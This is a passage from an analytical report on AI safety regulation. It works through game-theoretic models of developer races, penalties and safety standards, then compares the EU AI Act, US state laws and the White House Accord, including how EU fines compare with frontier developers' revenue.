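| 0.50 for the general developer | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| 0.50 for the general developer and 1.00 for the specialist | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Standards below 0.375 change nothing in this example, because the general developer earns more by continuing to contribute. Standards between 0.375 and 0.50 lower safety. This harmful range is narrower if the general developer receives less of the revenue, because it then gains less from leaving the work to the specialist.

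A strict standard for the specialist alone raises safety to 1.00, but the general developer contributes just enough to keep the specialist in business and takes all the profit. If the specialist's costs were slightly higher than expected, it would leave the market. With standards for both companies, safety doubles and each company's profit rises by a third.

The companies could have agreed to do this much without a regulator, but neither could have relied on the other. Once the general developer had contributed 0.50, the specialist would have earned more by adding only 0.25. The general developer could foresee this, so it would not have contributed 0.50. Regulation is a commitment device here, because it makes a promise believable by taking away the option to break it. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why companies sometimes ask for regulation, apart from any wish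 to keep out competitors.

The backfire still occurs when the companies can renegotiate their revenue shares. With a standard of 0.49 for the specialist, the split that maximises their joint profit gives the general developer about 88% of the revenue. Each company then contributes 0.245 to safety, so final safety is still 0.49, and the specialist earns nothing.

The full model includes performance as well as safety. Laufer and colleagues prove that at least one weak standard backfires whenever both companies would invest in both qualities without regulation, given costs of the same quadratic form. A minimum standard can't reduce safety if the market would provide none without it. A standard that applies only to the general developer never backfires, although it may lower that company's profit.

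The model includes no rival developers and assumes that the specialist can make up for whatever the general developer leaves out. That is plausible for false answers about a hospital's services. But a hospital software company can do little about an AI model's ability to help someone build a biological weapon, especially if other customers can use the same AI model directly. For such dangers, even a strict rule would fail if it bound only specialists. A safety standard also has to correspond to something regulators can measure, and a legal duty to publish a safety plan does not set a minimum level of safety.

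### When penalties stop worthwhile risks

A general developer facing rivals may skip precautions to get ahead, even if no specialist would make up for them. In the dilemma zone of Han and colleagues' race model, this behaviour spreads even though it is against the players' common interest. The zone covers disaster probabilities from 33% to 78% if unsafe players move 1.5 times as fast as safe ones. Han and colleagues test whether the players can stop unsafe behaviour from spreading by penalising or rewarding each other.

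A penalty slows a rival that skipped precautions in the previous round, but it also slows the player who imposes it. In practice, a developer might penalize a rival by reporting its misconduct or refusing to share research with it. Suppose the penalty takes one step per round from each player, so that the unsafe rival slows from 1.5 steps to 0.5 and the safe player stops. By the paper's condition, players who use this penalty prevail over unsafe ones when the probability of disaster is above about 60%, instead of 78%. If the penalty stops both players, those who use it prevail throughout the dilemma zone. Even a penalty that hurts both sides equally can work, because it keeps the unsafe player from getting the prize quickly.

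Penalties don't permanently prevent unsafe development. Once unsafe players have disappeared, a safe player who would never penalise anyone does just as well as one who would. If enough players stop being willing to penalise, unsafe development can return.

Cheap, powerful penalties cause a different problem when the risk of disaster is low. Take a disaster probability of 20%, below the dilemma zone. If two safe players each earn 1 per round, two unsafe players each earn:

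1.5 × (1 − 0.2) = 1.2

Going faster is worth the risk here. But suppose a safe player can slow an unsafe rival from 1.5 steps per round to 0.3 by slowing itself from 1 to 0.8. The safe player then wins the whole prize and earns about 1.6 per round. Other players copy it until everyone develops safely and earns 1, a sixth less than before. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation.

Rewards don't have this effect in their model. A player can give up some speed to help another safe player move faster, for example by sharing staff or knowledge. If the other player gains no more speed than the helper gives up, the help achieves nothing. If the helper gives up 1.5 steps and the other player gains 3, players who reward each other prevail over unsafe ones at disaster probabilities above 44%. But a safe player who accepts help without returning it always does better than one who returns it, so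 players who give rewards stay rare. In the dilemma zone, penalties work at least as well as rewards unless the incentives both require giving up a lot of speed and have a very large effect relative to the speed given up.

Han and colleagues conclude that rewards are better when nobody knows how dangerous a technology is, and that penalties suit technologies known to be dangerous, such as new aircraft and medical products. This advice is harder to apply to frontier AI. Their model leaves out harm to outsiders, so a penalty that looks excessive in it might still be justified. Rewards that help careful developers move faster could also bring dangerous capabilities sooner. Funding their safety work without helping them build stronger models would avoid this, but it would not help them win the race.

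The penalties work by reducing speed. Han and colleagues report that their results hold even if unsafe players sometimes lose everything they earned in a round. When the final prize is much larger than the income earned along the way, taking away some of that income hardly changes behaviour. A regulator that fines a developer a small share of its sales may therefore have much less influence than one that can delay its models.

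### Why developers in Gan's model race

Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* separates the reasons why developers go too fast. A developer weighs each month of delay against the danger it would avoid. Gan calls the smallest reduction in cumulative hazard that would make it accept another month its hurdle:

Hurdle = N·r + κ·(N − 1)·π

The main scenario has three developers (N = 3) and a monthly discount rate (r) of 0.25%. The prize is half of the industry's final value (π = 0.5). κ measures how strongly an early arrival improves a developer's odds of winning the prize, and is set to 0.075. At that value, a developer one year ahead of two rivals who are tied with each other would have a 55% chance of winning, compared with one in three if all three were tied.

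The hurdle of about 8.3% a month has three parts:

- Impatience accounts for 0.25 percentage points, because each developer prefers to receive the value of advanced AI sooner.
- Neglect of the danger to others adds 0.5 points. Each developer causes a third of the industry's added danger if it speeds up, and weighs only that third against its own gain.
- The contest for the prize adds 7.5 points, because a month's delay gives rivals a better chance of winning.

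A rule that applies to all developers has a hurdle of only 0.25%, because nobody loses ground when everyone slows down together and the rule takes the whole industry's danger into account. The table shows the main scenario with one or both of the other forces removed.

| Forces besides impatience | Hurdle per month | Compute for capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest and neglect of others | 8.3% | 50% | 75% |
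| Contest only | 2.75% | 3.1% | 33% |
| Neglect of others only | 0.75% | 0.33% | 12% |
| Neither, as under a common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 6% |

The chance of catastrophe is 69 percentage points higher under racing than under the common rule. Removing the contest first closes 63 of those points, or 91% of the gap. But if developers already took account of all the danger they caused, removing the contest would close only 39% of the gap. The order matters because a developer that counts only a third of the danger weighs everything it gains from speed, including better odds of the prize, three times as heavily relative to that danger.

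The balance shifts if full-speed development carries a 25% chance of catastrophe. In that case, removing the contest closes 69% of the gap if this is done first and 20% if it is done second.

A regulator could rarely remove the contest completely. In the main scenario, making an early arrival half as decisive lowers the research share from 50% to 8% and the chance of catastrophe to 49%. Making it twice as decisive raises the research share to 95%, the model's maximum. Rules that help customers switch between models might weaken the contest, but they would do little if the prize is control over the first system that surpasses human scientists.

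### What the Accord changes

The White House Accord dates from 29 September 2026. Five of its six signatories develop frontier models (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI), and the sixth is the chipmaker Nvidia. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes the one-page document's four layers. Internal controls track whether models behave as intended during training and deployment, and an internal team checks those controls. An outside auditor assesses whether the controls work, and an independent committee of the board reviews the audits and has problems fixed.

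None of this changes any term in the hurdle, so Gan expects the race to continue at the same speed. The audits might still lead developers to do more safety work or to do it better, but some of the benefit would be lost because developers would respond to the lower danger by speeding up. If safety research became 25% more productive, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63% at an unchanged pace. But developers raise their research share from 50% to 61%, so the chance falls only to 66%, and about a quarter of the improvement is lost. This effect is milder than the backfire in Laufer and colleagues' model, because the world still ends up safer.

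The same response helps explain why raising every developer's safety share to 25% still leaves a 53.6% chance of catastrophe. The racing developers increase their research share to 75%, leaving no compute for customers. Adding a common rule on research lowers the chance to 4.1%. With the usual 5% safety share, the common rule results in a 5.8% chance.

If only one of the three developers cuts its research share to the level of the common rule, its rivals reduce theirs from 50% to only 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, and this reduction is about a quarter of what the same limit would achieve if it applied to all three.

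Gan's conclusion about the Accord may be too pessimistic in one respect. In the model, audits increase safety work, but each developer still chooses its own speed. A real auditor might find a fault that the board committee insists on fixing before training continues, which would slow the developer down. OpenAI's pauses show that a company's own findings can have this effect. But unlike a common limit, a serious finding at one developer would still let a rival carry on if it had no such finding or a less careful auditor.

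A common limit could also conflict with competition law. The Accord's signatories promise to meet regularly to set safety standards, and Gan notes that this may raise antitrust concerns even though they have not agreed to restrict research. An agreement among companies to develop more slowly would probably raise stronger concerns, so a common rule may need government backing.

### The rules in December 2026

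The EU AI Act regulates both general-purpose models and high-risk uses, and its rules for general-purpose models took effect first, in August 2025. In Laufer and colleagues' model, this is the safer order because a standard that applies only to the general-purpose developer can't backfire. Developers of the most capable models must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations.

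California and New York focus on disclosure, requiring large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state. Illinois has a similar transparency law. Disclosure can embarrass a careless developer or give a court evidence against it. But it doesn't set a minimum level of safety, so a developer can comply by accurately describing weak precautions.

| Rule | Does it bind all rivals? | Does it reach internal models? | Can it stop a release? | Enforcement |
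|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | All that offer a general-purpose model in the EU, with the strictest duties for the most capable | Partly; models kept for purely internal research are largely outside it | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model in the EU, but does not approve models in advance | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, since August 2026 |
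| California's law | Mainly large frontier developers within the state's reach | Yes; they must report their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | No advance approval | Civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Mainly large frontier developers within the state's reach | Partly, through the safety framework | No advance approval | Takes effect on 1 January 2027; up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
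| White House Accord | Six signatories, one of which mainly sells chips | Yes; its controls cover training | Only if the company's own board acts | No penalties |

None of these rules binds every rival. The state laws largely spare smaller companies, and a developer that trains a capable model with less compute may fall below the thresholds in Europe and California. A foreign company that publishes a model's weights can also affect competition without setting up a business in either place. The Accord leaves out even some large American companies, and Baker Botts reports that the Accord's controls don't appear to apply to the wider industry.

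The EU's rule has the strongest penalties, including fines and removal of a model from the market, but the least reach inside a company, because a developer can use a new model for its own research without offering it to Europeans. California requires developers to report on such use, but the reports are mainly meant to inform officials, and the public and rival developers may learn little from them. The Accord covers models from the start of training, but a company that ignores it faces no penalty. When a race depends on what rivals can see, rules need to cover internal models and make some of the results visible, and none of the four fully does both.

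The Accord has gained deadlines since September. At a meeting on 3 December, the signatories agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 and aim to have a board committee review their compliance by then. These dates make a broken promise easier to notice, but they don't give the government a right to see the audits or order a remedy.

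A federal agency might still be able to act if a signatory misled the public about its controls. Baker Botts reports that the Federal Trade Commission is already investigating several AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices. A new federal task force is considering how existing liability laws apply to AI. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), its report on AI's risks and opportunities is due 120 days after the task force was created on 4 October, or around the start of February.

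Under an order that President Trump signed in June, the federal government also seeks a month of access to advanced models before their release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Crowell & Moring describe the arrangement as voluntary. A month may be enough for officials to find a serious danger, particularly if they test alongside the developer, but the order gives them no clear power to hold back a dangerous model.

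### Fines compared with the gains from speed

The EU bases its percentage fine on a company's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year. This weakens the fine for a company that grows quickly. Anthropic's reported revenue for 2025 was about $4.6 billion, so the largest percentage fine on that basis would be:

3% × $4.6 billion = $138 million

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $11.6 billion, or about $127 million a day, so the maximum fine would have cost it roughly one day's revenue.

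For any company, the maximum in days of current revenue is:

0.03 × 365 ÷ growth ≈ 11 ÷ growth

Growth here means current annualized revenue divided by the previous year's revenue. A company that hasn't grown would lose about 11 days of revenue to the fine. Anthropic's annualized second-quarter revenue was ten times its 2025 revenue, so it would lose about one day. The companies with the most to gain from an early release therefore face the smallest fines relative to their current sales.

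Suppose a developer could avoid a one-quarter delay by skipping a required test. For a company with Anthropic's third-quarter revenue and growth of 10% a quarter, the delay would cost $7.9 billion over the following year, based on the earlier calculation. Even if the company were certain to pay it, a $138 million fine would be less than 2% of that cost. If the Commission had a one-in-four chance of proving the violation, the expected fine would be under $35 million.

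The maximum fine will rise as it comes to reflect more recent revenue. If Anthropic's fourth-quarter revenue matches October's rate, its 2026 total will be about $53 billion, and the maximum fine in 2027 will be $1.6 billion. That is still a fifth of the cost of the delay. California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation equals about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate.

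If 15% of Anthropic's sales came from the EU, losing access to that market for three months would cost about $2.6 billion at third-quarter sales levels, more than 18 times the fine based on 2025 revenue. The loss might be smaller at first, because Anthropic could sell some of the freed capacity elsewhere, and larger later if European customers switched to a rival and stayed there.

The Commission would also have to consider those customers, because withdrawing a model that hospitals, banks and software companies use every day could disrupt their work. Their governments might press for an exception. The threat of withdrawal is most believable before customers depend on a model, so wider deployment can weaken the EU's strongest power.
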